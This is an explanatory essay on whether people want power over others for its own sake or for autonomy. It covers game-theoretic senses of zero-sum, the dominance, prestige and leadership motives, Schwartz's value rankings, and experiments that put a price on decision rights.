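# The desire for power over others, and whether power is positive-, zero- or negative-sum

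## Power over others, power to act, and the meaning of zero-sum

The desire for power over others is the wish to determine what other people do or what they get. One question is whether anyone holds this wish for its own sake, or whether people seek power only for the money, safety and freedom it brings. Another is whether one person's gain in power has to be somebody else's loss, or whether a group's total power can rise or fall. The two questions are related because a person who wants to stand above others wants something that not everybody can have, while a person who wants power as a tool may be content for others to have just as much.

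Loose use of two terms makes both questions harder to answer. "Power" refers to more than one kind of ability. "Zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, and its everyday meaning is now very different from its technical one.

### Power over, power to, and autonomy

*Power over* is the ability to determine or change what another person does or gets. A manager who decides what her staff earn has power over them. *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, whether or not they affect anyone else. If the manager also sets her own hours, and can leave at three on Fridays when she wants to, she has this kind of power. *Autonomy* is freedom from other people's control over one's own outcomes. The manager has autonomy over her hours if no superior can overrule her timetable.

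A person can have any one of power over others, power to act, and autonomy without having the others. If head office took away the manager's pay decisions but let her keep control of her own hours, she would lose power over her staff and keep her autonomy. It could also do the reverse. A self-employed translator with no boss and no clients has plenty of autonomy but very little power to do anything that costs money. But autonomy and power over others can overlap. If somebody has to mind the office whenever the manager leaves early, her control of her own hours is also control of theirs, and an observer who sees her fight for it cannot tell which of the two she wants.

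Political theorists have argued for decades about how power over others relates to power to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets out the main positions. Max Weber's definition, the chance that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance, describes power over. Hanna Pitkin instead connected power with ability, tracing the word to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able". Some theorists treat power over as a kind of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will. Pitkin and others hold that the two phrases have different meanings and should not be merged. On the definitions just given, the two overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, a manager who does not care what her staff earn still has power over them, even though it gets her no outcome she wants. This matters for the question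 of motive because someone who wanted power purely for its own sake would want it even if it brought no other outcome they wanted.

The best-known definition of power over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B so far as A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, and yet he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers. Dahl then made this into a number, which he labelled *M* after the German *Macht*:

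*M* = P(B does *x*, if A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, if A does not do *w*)

Suppose a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. His professor threatens to fail him if he does not read it, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. The professor's power over Jones in this matter, *M*, is 0.98. *M* is zero if A's action makes no difference, and negative if it makes what A wants less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

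The number applies to one threat and one kind of response, and Dahl did not claim that it measured anybody's power in general. His definition also does not require that B lose. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, points out that a conscientious teacher changes what pupils do for the pupils' own good, and that Dahl's wording does not include the assumptions needed to conclude that B acts against B's own interests. The definition is too narrow in one respect, because it concerns only what B does. A manager who cuts an employee's salary may leave the employee with less money without changing what the employee does. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, collects several later definitions, including one by Randall Bartlett that counts changes in another person's welfare as well as in their decisions. The phrase "does or gets" covers both conduct and welfare.

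### Power as a means and power as an end

Bertrand Russell used a far wider notion in *Power* (1938), where he defined the love of power, in its broadest sense, as the desire to produce intended effects on the outside world, including both people and things. Everyone has this desire, because anyone who wants something they can't get at once also wants the ability to get it. This applies to kind desires as well as cruel ones. Someone who loves a neighbour, for example, will want the power to make the neighbour happy, so condemning all love of power would mean condemning that wish too.

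Russell distinguished between desiring power as a means and desiring it as an end. Someone who wants power as a means first has some other desire, then seeks a position from which to fulfil it. Someone who wants power as an end chooses objectives according to how likely they are to be achieved. In Russell's political example, one man enters public life to get certain measures passed, while another wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it.

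The distinction is sound, but the illustration is weaker. The second politician may want office for the salary, reputation and perhaps pension that personal success brings, which would again make power a means. Russell also defines power broadly, as power to act, and his examples of people who enjoy exercising it include a man who has learnt to combat yellow fever. Someone might love that sort of mastery for its own sake without wanting to rule anybody. So the claim that some people have an *intrinsic preference for power* over others needs a stricter test than Russell gave: they must be willing to give something up for such power when it brings them no outcome they prefer. Our manager would pass this test if she took a pay cut to keep her say over salaries that she had no other reason to care about.

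### Games, payoffs and totals

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff, which economists call a utility, is a number that represents how much the player wants the result, all things considered. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

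In De Luca's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1. If both defect, each gets −5. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −6. Each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (0 rather than −1) or defects (−5 rather than −6). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

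A game is *constant-sum* if the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every cell, and *zero-sum* if that total is zero. The Prisoner's Dilemma is neither, because the totals in its four cells are −2, −6, −6 and −10. Matching pennies is the standard example of a constant-sum game. Alice and Bob each name heads or tails, and Alice wins if they name the same side; otherwise Bob wins. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the total is always 1.

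*Positive-sum* and *negative-sum* differ in kind from these terms because they describe a total that ends above or below some baseline, which the rules of a game do not supply. A reader's comment under Demski's post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* gives the example of two people arm-wrestling for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum if they would otherwise have had to divide the bar, positive-sum if there would otherwise have been no bar, and negative-sum if each would otherwise have got a bar. People who argue about whether politics or war is negative-sum are often arguing, without noticing it, about what would have happened instead.

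A useful distinction between interactions and games comes up in the discussion after the post. An interaction is an event in a larger world, so one can compare the world in which it happened with a world in which it did not. A game in the technical sense has no outside world to compare it with, unless somebody adds a "do nothing" option and sets its payoff at zero. Even when the baseline is clear, "negative-sum" might mean that the total fell or that everybody lost, which is a much stronger claim. Similarly, a positive-sum change can leave one party badly off.

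### Why payoffs do not add up by themselves

The more awkward difficulty is that different players' payoffs have no common unit. A utility function represents only a player's preferences, including preferences between gambles. If Alice is indifferent between a middling result and a coin toss between her best and her worst, the middling result lies halfway between them on her scale. This stays true if we multiply all her numbers by 100 or add 7 to each. Her choices don't change, so the new numbers describe the same player. Since nothing ties her unit to Bob's, adding her payoff to his is like adding a temperature in Celsius to one in Fahrenheit.

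In matching pennies, subtracting one half from every payoff changes the total from 1 to zero. Multiplying Alice's original payoffs by 100, as Demski does, makes the total 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins. The game is then no longer constant-sum, but neither player has a reason to play differently. Adding utilities across people therefore requires an extra assumption about how one person's gains compare with another's, which has to come from outside the theory, usually from ethics. De Luca notes that his model, which represents influence by mixing one player's payoff into another's, requires some form of comparison between their utilities.

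What survives every such rescaling is opposition. A two-player game is *strictly competitive* if, whenever a change in the players' strategies makes one of them better off, it makes the other worse off, and this has to hold for *mixed strategies* too, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. Robert Aumann, in a survey of game theory from 1987, asserted that such games are just zero-sum games with the payoffs suitably relabelled. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, could find no proof of this anywhere, and some authors had been treating strictly competitive games as a wider class. They supplied two proofs. If *a* is the first player's payoff in any cell and *b* is the second player's loss, then

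*b* = λ*a* + μ

for some positive number λ and some number μ, the same for all cells. Stretch and shift one player's scale accordingly and the payoffs sum to zero everywhere.

In rough outline, the simpler of the two proofs begins by rescaling the first player's payoffs and the second player's losses so that each set of numbers runs from 0 to 1. Under strict competition, both sets must reach their highest values in the same cells, and likewise their lowest. If the two numbers differed in any other cell, there would be a cell where the gap was widest. By mixing strategies between a cell where both numbers are 1 and a cell where both are 0, the players could give the first player exactly the payoff of the widest-gap cell. Strict competition would then require the second player's loss to match that cell's as well, so the average gap over the mixture would equal the widest gap. But the mixture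 gives some weight to a cell with no gap, so the average must be smaller than the widest gap. This contradiction shows that the rescaled numbers are the same in every cell.

The clause about mixed strategies matters because two players can rank the results in exactly opposite order and still have something to bargain over. Suppose one player can choose among three results worth 0, 5 and 10 to that player and 10, 9 and 0 to the other. An even gamble between the two extremes is worth 5 to each of them on average, while the middle result is worth 5 to the first and 9 to the second. The first player is indifferent between the gamble and the middle result, but the second is much better off with the middle result. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, warn that older statements of the theorem can miss this. They also extend the theorem beyond games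 with a finite list of actions, to any two-person game in which players can blend their strategies and payoffs respond in proportion to the blend.

On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the outcomes of a strictly competitive game all lie on a straight line that slopes downward. Rescaling the payoffs changes how steep the line is but never makes it slope upward. Demski proposes calling such games "completely adversarial", which is a better name than "zero-sum" because it conveys that moving from one outcome to another never benefits both players. The proposal is meant for two-player games. With three players, a constant total is a far weaker condition, since any two-player game becomes zero-sum if one adds a bystander whose payoff is minus the sum of the others'. The original two players may still have good reason to cooperate.

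### Votes, earnings and power in one firm

When people call a struggle for power zero-sum, they may be adding up resources such as votes, seats or money, or they may be adding up payoffs, or power itself. A firm owned by two partners, A and B, can serve as a test case. The partners divide 100% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. The earnings below are in thousands.

| Who controls the firm | Votes, A and B | A earns | B earns | Total earnings |
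|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 and 40 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| B | 40 and 60 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Nobody (deadlock) | 50 and 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Votes are constant-sum because every vote A gains is one that B loses. Earnings are not constant-sum, since their total ranges from 40 to 110. Whether B's control counts as positive-sum again depends on the baseline. It adds 45 to total earnings compared with deadlock, but subtracts 25 compared with A's control.

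If the partners care only about money, their interests are not opposed, because both earn the most when A runs the firm and the least in deadlock. B earns 50 when A is in charge and only 45 when B is. If B knows this and still holds out for a majority, B is giving up 5 for something other than income. B might want power over A, but might equally want freedom from A, who would otherwise decide how much B takes home. The figures are consistent with either motive.

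Because both partners gain from A's control, it is best however one weighs A's money against B's. The weighting would matter if B earned 65 when in control. The totals would then be 110 under A and 105 under B, so A's control would still produce more money. But if B is much poorer than A and a unit of money is worth twice as much to B, the weighted totals are 160 and 170, and B's control comes out ahead. Adding up welfare, unlike adding up the firm's money, therefore requires a judgment about how much money is worth to each partner.

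This is the heart of Demski's complaint. People call theft zero-sum because it only moves property, and elections zero-sum because they only move power, and then they reason as though they had described a zero-sum game, whose payoffs would have to be utilities. Suppose utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, and suppose the two people's logarithms count equally. A thief who owns £100 and takes another £100 from somebody with £10,000 gains about 0.69, and the victim loses about 0.01. The pounds cancel and the utilities do not come close. (The sum leaves out fear and lost trust, and one reader of the post thought that such side effects are usually far larger than whatever is at stake.)

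The error can lead to bad decisions. In a strictly competitive game, harming the opponent helps the player, and a player should guard against the opponent's best attack. If A applied that reasoning to the firm as well as to the votes, A would prefer deadlock to B's control because deadlock cuts B's earnings from 45 to 20, even though it also cuts A's own from 40 to 20. A modest remedy that came out of the discussion of the post is always to name the quantity, as in "zero-sum in votes" or "zero-sum in seats", which implies nothing about how well anyone ends up living.

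Even so, calling an election zero-sum in power assumes more than calling it zero-sum in seats. An election has a fixed number of offices to fill, but it does not follow that it hands out a fixed amount of power. Political theorists dispute, as Read puts it, whether one agent's gain of power entails an equivalent loss for others by definition, or whether there can be mutual gains and mutual losses. The question assumes that power has a total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as a kind of stuff that people possess in larger or smaller amounts. She argued that it is a relation and exists only in action. Dahl had a more practical worry. He saw no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. He therefore had no general way to compare his power to get ten students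 to an examination on a Friday afternoon, when they would rather have left town, with the New Haven police's power to stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit.

In the firm, at least, the partners are trying to influence the same decisions, so Dahl's *M* allows a fair comparison of their power. When A has 60% of the votes, A's support raises a proposal's chance of passing from 0 to 1 and B's support changes nothing, so their values of *M* add up to 1. The values would be the same if A had 90%. Transferring 30% of the votes therefore need not change either partner's power, which is why game theorists have built special indices to calculate power from votes. With an even split, a proposal passes only if both partners back it. If neither ever backs what the other wants, neither one's support makes any difference, and the total is 0. If each backs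 what the other wants nine times in ten, each partner's support raises the chance of passing from 0 to 0.9, and the total is 1.8, nearly twice what a sole ruler would have. Thomas Hobbes, who in one passage reduced power to the excess of one man's over another's, would have credited two equal rivals with none, but by Dahl's measure the partners' total power depends on how often they agree.

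## How common the wish for control is, and whether it is a wish for autonomy

Psychologists have measured the desire for power for decades. In their best-known method, people look at a few ambiguous pictures, perhaps of two people talking across a desk, and write a short story about each. A trained coder marks every passage in which a character shows a concern with power, for example by threatening a rival, persuading somebody, giving unsolicited advice or worrying about his reputation. The number of marked passages, adjusted for the length of the stories, is the writer's score for the *power motive*, or need for power. David McClelland and David Winter, the psychologists most closely associated with the method, assumed that people who care about power will put it into a story even when the picture does not call for it. One attraction of the method is that the writers don't have to admit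 to wanting power, and usually don't know what the coder is looking for.

It is less clear what the score measures. Winter's definition, which Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) quote in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, covers a concern with "having impact on others, arousing strong emotions in others, or maintaining reputation and prestige". By that definition, a tyrant, a comedian who makes audiences laugh and a surgeon admired throughout a hospital could all write high-scoring stories, though only the tyrant needs to want power over anybody.

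McClelland's idea of the motive also includes something close to autonomy. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* describes people with a strong power motive as enjoying influence over others and disliking the prospect of outside influence on themselves. So someone with a high score might want to give orders or just to stop taking them. The same article lists research that linked the motive to gambling risks, autocratic business decisions and keeping more of the money in a sharing task, while *The benefits of prosocial power motivation in leadership* cites a large body of research that linked it to effective leadership and career progress. One motive could lead to all of this, but Suessenbach and colleagues point out that results also differ by which power-motive scale is used, which suggests that the scales do not all measure the same thing.

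### Dominance, prestige and leadership

Suessenbach and colleagues therefore split the power motive into three. The *dominance motive* is the wish to coerce others into doing one's will. The *prestige motive* is the wish for admiration and respect, mainly for one's skills and knowledge. The *leadership motive* is the wish to take initiative and responsibility in a group and direct it towards a common goal. Each motive matches a way of getting power. People can take power by force, receive it freely from admirers, or be granted it by a group that needs a coordinator. Their examples are Stalin for dominance, Stephen Hawking for prestige and Angela Merkel for leadership.

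To test the division, the researchers narrowed 57 statements and goals to ten for each motive, with shorter versions of six and four. They then gave the questionnaire to 400 people and checked how many underlying traits were needed to account for the pattern of answers. Models with one or two traits fitted badly. A model with three fitted well, at least with six items per motive, and it fitted better still with an added general factor affecting every item. The researchers interpret this factor as a common hope of gaining power. It accounted for 47% of the variation the items shared, and the separate motives accounted for the other 53%.

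People who want to dominate therefore also tend to want admiration and to want to lead, but the correlations between the scales were only about 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that the scales ranked people identically. The general factor may also partly reflect something other than power, because people who more readily admit to ambition, or who tend to agree with statements, would score higher on all of the scales.

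People high in the dominance motive reported more anger and verbal aggression. Those high in prestige were more afraid of losing their reputation and reported stronger moral concerns, while those high in leadership were emotionally steadier and more helpful. In dictator games, where one player decides how to divide money with another, only dominance independently predicted hostile or retaliatory play. Only leadership independently predicted a higher rank at work, though this doesn't settle whether dominance succeeds.

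A second study gave 250 people an older, very widely used questionnaire, the dominance scale of the Personality Research Form. Their scores correlated at 0.89 with the leadership motive. Once the leadership and prestige motives were taken into account, the dominance motive added almost nothing to the prediction of those scores. Researchers who use this scale to study dominance are therefore mostly measuring a wish to lead.

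Leadership still involves power over others, because a leader decides what other people do, even if they are glad to have the decision made for them. The dominance motive is a wish for only the kind of power over others that rests on force, threat or pressure. Somebody might dislike bullying and still badly want to be in charge, and a count of people with high dominance scores would miss them. Counting everybody with a high leadership score would include too many people, since some of them want to achieve the common goal and would be happy to see a competent colleague take over.

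The study gives only a hint of how common the dominance motive is. Scores on the four-item dominance scale clustered towards the low end, with a tail of higher scores, but scores on the longer versions were roughly normally distributed. Men scored higher than women by a little over half a standard deviation. These results don't show what percentage of people want to dominate others, because no particular score separates a mild liking for getting one's way from a desire to dominate.

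Suessenbach and colleagues also suggest that the dominance motive is "functionally autonomous". They mean that evolution favoured ancestors who dominated others, because dominance brought food and mates, and that their descendants now want to dominate even when it brings them nothing. If this is right, the dominance motive includes an intrinsic preference for power over others. The questionnaire cannot establish this, though, because a man who bullies his colleagues purely to get the best shifts could tick the same boxes as a man who enjoys the bullying.

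### Where power ranks among values

Questionnaires about motives measure how much people want power, but give little idea of how much they want it compared with other things. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed a survey that allows this comparison. Respondents rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz groups most of the values into ten broader types.

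Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared results from 63 nations. They used representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 school teachers from 56 and about 19,000 college students from 54. Power came last of the ten value types in all three sets. The table gives the average ratings for six of the types, adjusted for national differences in how people use the scale.

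| Value type | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Self-direction, which covers independence, freedom and choosing one's own goals, is the value in the survey closest to autonomy. It scored about two points above power in every set. American students rated power at 2.67, above the international student average of 2.39, but it was still their lowest-rated value.

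This appears to be strong evidence that people in most countries care much more about running their own lives than about running other people's, though some of the gap may come from how the survey groups its items. The power score averages ratings of social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image, but a person can want money or a good name without wanting to control others. Meanwhile, the item "influential" counts towards achievement, which ranks in the middle. Schwartz later refined the theory into 19 narrower values to deal with this kind of mixing. The refined version separates dominance over people from control of material and social resources, makes concern with public image a value of its own called "face", and divides self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action. It keeps achievement separate from all of these. A ranking based on the refined values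 is a better guide to how much people value control over others, because the old power score also depends on how much they care about wealth.

An average rating, however cleanly measured, doesn't show how many people want power badly. An average of 2.4 could come from a country in which everybody rates power at 2.4, or from one in which nine people in ten rate it 2 and the tenth rates it 6. The standard deviations that Schwartz and Bardi report for power, between 0.41 and 0.55, don't distinguish these cases, because they measure variation among national averages rather than among individuals. The low ranking is good evidence that power is not most people's guiding principle, but it is compatible with a sizeable minority for whom it is. Such people might be easier to find among those who compete for high office than in a sample of teachers.

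The other difficulty is that respondents may not rate their values honestly. Schwartz and Bardi address this by citing evidence from Finland and Israel that people's general tendency to present themselves in a flattering light is unrelated to their ratings of values. This eases the worry that vain respondents distort the results more than frank ones, but it doesn't rule out a distortion that everybody shares. If all respondents lowered their rating of power by a point, the average would drop by a point, and the correlation between flattering self-presentation and ratings would still be zero.

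Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the ranking gives some reason to expect a shared distortion. They argue that societies teach people which values to hold. Groups need cooperation, and people who pursue power often harm or exploit others, so parents and teachers discourage it. If they are right, the survey measures, at least in part, what people have learnt to approve of. Respondents need not be lying, since a head of department might sincerely reject power as a guiding principle and still like having it.

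*Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* reports direct evidence of the disapproval. In one of its four studies, 397 people recruited online imagined either people who have power or people who lack it, then rated how typical it would be of them to cheat, lie, behave immorally and serve their own interests. The average rating was 4.74 for the powerful and 3.61 for the powerless on a seven-point scale, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. People who share this belief have a reason to play down any wish for power, but also a reason not to want it. The paper cites earlier research in which people from lower social classes were less inclined to seek power because they thought they would have to behave immorally to get it. A low rating can therefore reflect either a concealed desire or real reluctance, and the survey alone is not enough to distinguish them.

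### Wanting influence and wanting to be left alone

Someone who says they want a position of power might want to control other people, or might want to stop other people from controlling them. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) set out to separate these reasons in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, using nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. They call control over others *influence* and freedom from others' control *autonomy*.

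The researchers concluded that people want power to control their own lives rather than other people. Those who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, whereas experiencing power as influence over others did not predict the desire for it. Gaining autonomy also reduced the desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

The nine studies included both experiments and correlational work. In some, the researchers measured autonomy and influence to see which accounted for the link between a person's position and their desire for power. In others, they altered autonomy or influence directly, which is better evidence of cause and effect because it rules out other explanations, such as confident people reporting more of everything.

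Two of the experiments, with 205 people in the United States and 181 in India, used a memory task. Participants described an occasion on which they had control over others, had no control over others, were free of other people's control, or were under it. They then rated how much influence and autonomy they had had. *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) pooled these data with those from similar experiments. Participants who recalled controlling others reported more influence than those who recalled having no control over others, by 1.62 standard deviations, and those who recalled being free of control reported more autonomy than those who recalled being under it, by 2.10. Both effects are very large by the standards of psychology, although the margins of error are wide. They show that the task brought the intended experiences to mind, but they do not measure how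 much those experiences changed the desire for power.

Lammers and colleagues also found that people who could choose to increase either their autonomy or their influence more often chose autonomy. Leach and colleagues note that an earlier study by Van Dijke and Poppe found the same preference.

*Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* adapted its scales from Lammers and colleagues. The autonomy scale covers whether people "are able to do whatever they want to do", can follow their own wishes, can freely choose what to do, and are independent of others. Only the last is plainly about freedom from other people's control. Being able to do whatever one wants is power to act, which, on Russell's account, everyone wants. It would include ordering people about, if that is what one wants. The influence scale covers whether people lead, influence and control others, but also whether they "are responsible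 for other people". Many who would enjoy the control might not want the responsibility. If the original scales were worded in much the same way, they biased the comparison towards autonomy.

This means that "autonomy" in these studies covers more than not having a boss, and that a person could score high on the desire for it while also wanting power over other people. It does not explain the whole result. For instance, the choice between autonomy and influence doesn't obviously depend on how the rating scales were worded.

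*Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* found that describing someone as having either more autonomy or more influence led participants to expect more immorality. People apparently distrust someone nobody can control almost as readily as someone who controls others. This weakens the objection that people admit to wanting autonomy but hide their wish for influence because only influence looks bad, though stigma could still affect influence more.

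### Choice as a substitute for power

If people want power mainly for the control it gives them over their own lives, then other ways of getting that control should substitute for power. Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011) had already tested this idea in *Power and Choice*. They defined power as control over other people and choice as the ability to select a preferred course of action, and argued that both satisfy the same need for personal control.

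As predicted, their six experiments found that people who lacked either power or choice wanted the other more, and that getting it helped satisfy their need for control. Once people had one, adding the other did less to satisfy that need. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* summarises the research as showing that people without power are eager for choice, while people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

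Having many options gives a person no power over others. So if having more choice makes people want power less, they must have wanted it at least partly for something other than others' obedience. This supports Lammers and colleagues' conclusion, but through choice rather than freedom from other people's influence.

The substitution also works in the other direction, but there the two sets of findings are harder to reconcile. Inesi and colleagues found that power reduced the desire for choice, so power over others seems to have satisfied some need. Lammers and colleagues found that gaining influence did not change the desire for power. The explanation may be that "power" in the choice experiments brought autonomy as well as influence, as a senior job often seems to. People expect the two to go together. Participants in *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* rated imagined powerful people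 as far more influential and far more autonomous than the powerless, by more than two standard deviations in each case. An experiment that makes people feel powerful may well make them feel free too, and that feeling may be what reduces their wish for more options.

The findings may also concern different desires, in which case they don't conflict. Someone who has just been put in charge could lose interest in having extra options and still want to be in charge of more.

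### Whether influence brings autonomy

Leach and colleagues then tested the assumption that power over others makes people freer. They had 298 university students write for seven minutes about a time when they had control over others, had none, were free of others' control, or were under it. A fifth group wrote about their last trip to buy groceries, as a neutral comparison. All the students then rated how much control they had had over what happened to other people and to themselves. The researchers combined these answers with data from 498 people in three earlier samples, including the American and Indian ones.

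They found that occasions of high influence were not also occasions of high autonomy, as they had expected them to be. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the autonomy people recalled when they were in control of others and the autonomy they recalled on other kinds of occasion. A positive number means more autonomy when in control.

| Comparison occasion | Difference in autonomy | 95% confidence interval |
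|---|---|---|
| Under other people's control | 1.41 | 0.78 to 2.04 |
| No control over others | 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.77 |
| Buying groceries | −0.09 | −0.69 to 0.51 |
| Free of other people's control | −0.70 | −1.29 to −0.11 |

Being in charge of other people felt much freer than being under someone else's control, about as free as going to the shops, and less free than being left alone. Leach and colleagues suggest that responsibility is the reason. Managers have to look after their staff, answer to their own superiors and submit to appraisals, and more control tends to bring more of these obligations.

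A survey of 266 students suggests the same conclusion. Their general sense of influence over others correlated only weakly (0.21) with their sense of control over their own lives. The correlation was strongest among students who were low in one or the other, and it mostly disappeared at higher levels.

The intervals in the table are wide, so a moderate positive or negative effect on autonomy remains possible. Results also varied considerably between samples. Leach and colleagues' own participants were mostly young women at a European university, whose memories of controlling others may more often be of babysitting than of running a company. Leach and colleagues also note tentative signs, in Lammers and colleagues' last study, of an exception at the very top of organisations, where people have no superior.

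If the main pattern is right, the wish for autonomy explains a junior clerk's desire for promotion better than it explains why a comfortable, independent person would want to rule. A position of influence would restore an ordinary amount of freedom to a clerk who spends all day under another person's control, but someone who already has that much freedom would gain little more by taking charge of others. That person might want influence for itself, or for money or status, or might be mistaken about how free they would feel. Leach and colleagues favour a version of this last explanation, suggesting that people find it easier to think of tyrants and fat-cat bankers than of power-holders weighed down by duties, and so overestimate the freedom that power brings.

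### Why gaining influence might leave the desire for power unchanged

Lammers and colleagues' conclusion relies partly on the inference that if getting something makes people want power less, they wanted power for that thing. This is reasonable for autonomy, which did reduce the desire for power. It is riskier to infer that if getting something doesn't reduce the desire, people didn't want power for it. If gaining influence doesn't reduce the desire for power, people may never have wanted influence, or they may have liked it and wanted more.

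Leach and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation, which favours Lammers and colleagues. Perhaps people seek influence as a means to autonomy, and when influence turns out not to bring much autonomy, they still want autonomy and so still desire power. Experiments might also give people too little influence to satisfy them, since remembering or imagining being in charge is a weak substitute for being in charge.

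If influence creates an appetite for more because people like it, those who associated power with influence should have wanted power more, even if no amount of influence satisfied them. Lammers and colleagues found no such connection. That counts against the appetite explanation for the average person, and it is a better argument than the failure of influence to satisfy, because it does not depend on how gaining influence changes the desire for it.

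The argument is still about averages. Suppose the prospect of influence makes a job two points more attractive on some scale to one person in five, and one point less attractive to two in five, who dread the responsibility. The remaining two in five do not care. The gains and losses cancel, so a researcher who looked only at the average would find that influence has no effect on how attractive the job is, even though a fifth of these people want power over others quite strongly.

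A related problem is that the American and Indian memory experiments had no neutral group. They compared people who recalled being free of control with people who recalled being under it, so any difference might arise because freedom reduces the desire for power or because being controlled increases it. Leach and colleagues make the same complaint about research on power generally. The distinction affects what "autonomy" should mean here. If the effect comes mostly from being controlled, the desire for power is largely a wish to escape from other people, and it should fade once they have escaped. If autonomy keeps reducing the desire well beyond that point, people want a positive kind of mastery over their lives, which is harder to satisfy.

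The evidence for the autonomy account is also less independent than the number of studies suggests. Joris Lammers and Adam Galinsky are both authors of the nine studies. Lammers is also an author of the later paper on whether influence brings autonomy, and Galinsky is an author of the choice experiments. The later paper did, however, report a result that contradicted one of its authors' own predictions. Other researchers have since taken up the distinction between influence and autonomy. *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, for example, treats control over others' outcomes and control over one's own as separate dimensions, and describes influence as something that can satisfy a need in its own right.

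On balance, Lammers and colleagues make a good case that the typical person who wants power wants it more for autonomy than for influence. Schwartz and Bardi's rankings fit that conclusion, despite mixing items. Neither set of results gives much reason to think that nobody wants influence for its own sake, and the dominance and leadership scales identify people who at least say they want something like it. An experimenter can test whether any of them mean it by offering power over another person at a price. According to *Allure of Power* (2025), economists had long studied people's taste for making their own decisions but had largely ignored the appeal of control over what happens to others.

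## Experiments that put a price on power over others

Economists needed several attempts to design a test in which people pay for power over others and get nothing else they want in return. They began with the *decision right*, the right to make a choice that affects oneself, others or both, and looked for people who would pay more for it than it could earn them.

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening gave one player, the principal, the right to make a decision, which the principal could hand over to another player, the agent. Principals often kept the right even when both players would have earned more if the principal had given it up. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz estimated how much such a right was worth to its holder beyond the money it brought. This extra value was larger when more money was at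 stake and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. They argued that dislike of risk, concern for the other player and an illusion of control could not explain it.

But a principal who keeps the right decides both her own earnings and the agent's, and also stops the agent from deciding hers. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish a wish to affect someone else's payoff from a dislike of being affected by someone else's decision. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. Participants bet on themselves more often than their own estimates of the chances justified, so they gave up expected earnings for a choice that gave them no say over what the partner earned.

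### Freedom, power and interference

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, separated these motives by asking whose preferences each person's outcome depends on. A person has *freedom* to the extent that her outcome depends on her own preferences. She has *power* to the extent that another person's outcome depends on her preferences, and she faces *interference* to the extent that her outcome depends on another person's preferences.

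The definitions depend on whether the result would have changed if somebody had wanted something different. Picking one of two identical envelopes is an action, but it gives no freedom, because the contents would be the same whatever the person wanted. A person can also lack freedom without facing interference. For example, when a worker's bonus depends on a coin toss, neither the worker's wishes nor anyone else's affect the result.

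In Neri and Rommeswinkel's example, two people in an organisation have two decisions to make, and each decision affects them both. If one person makes both decisions, she has freedom and power and faces no interference, while her colleague has neither freedom nor power and faces interference. If each makes one decision, both have some freedom and some power and face some interference.

In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, one player bid for the right to make a choice that affected both players' earnings. If the bid failed, the other player made the choice. The researchers varied how much freedom and power the right carried, and how much interference it prevented, to see how the bids changed. A higher bid also made the bidder's earnings more certain, so they measured players' attitudes to risk in a separate game and compared the actual bids with the bids those attitudes implied.

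On average, bidders valued the right at about 20% of the stake, on top of its effect on their earnings. The stake is the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs, so if these were €15 and €5, the extra value would be about €2. *Interference aversion*, the dislike of having one's own outcome depend on another person's preferences, best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. Neri and Rommeswinkel found only weak evidence that people valued freedom or power. These results, which come from bids of real money, agree with Lammers and colleagues' conclusion that people want power for autonomy more than for influence.

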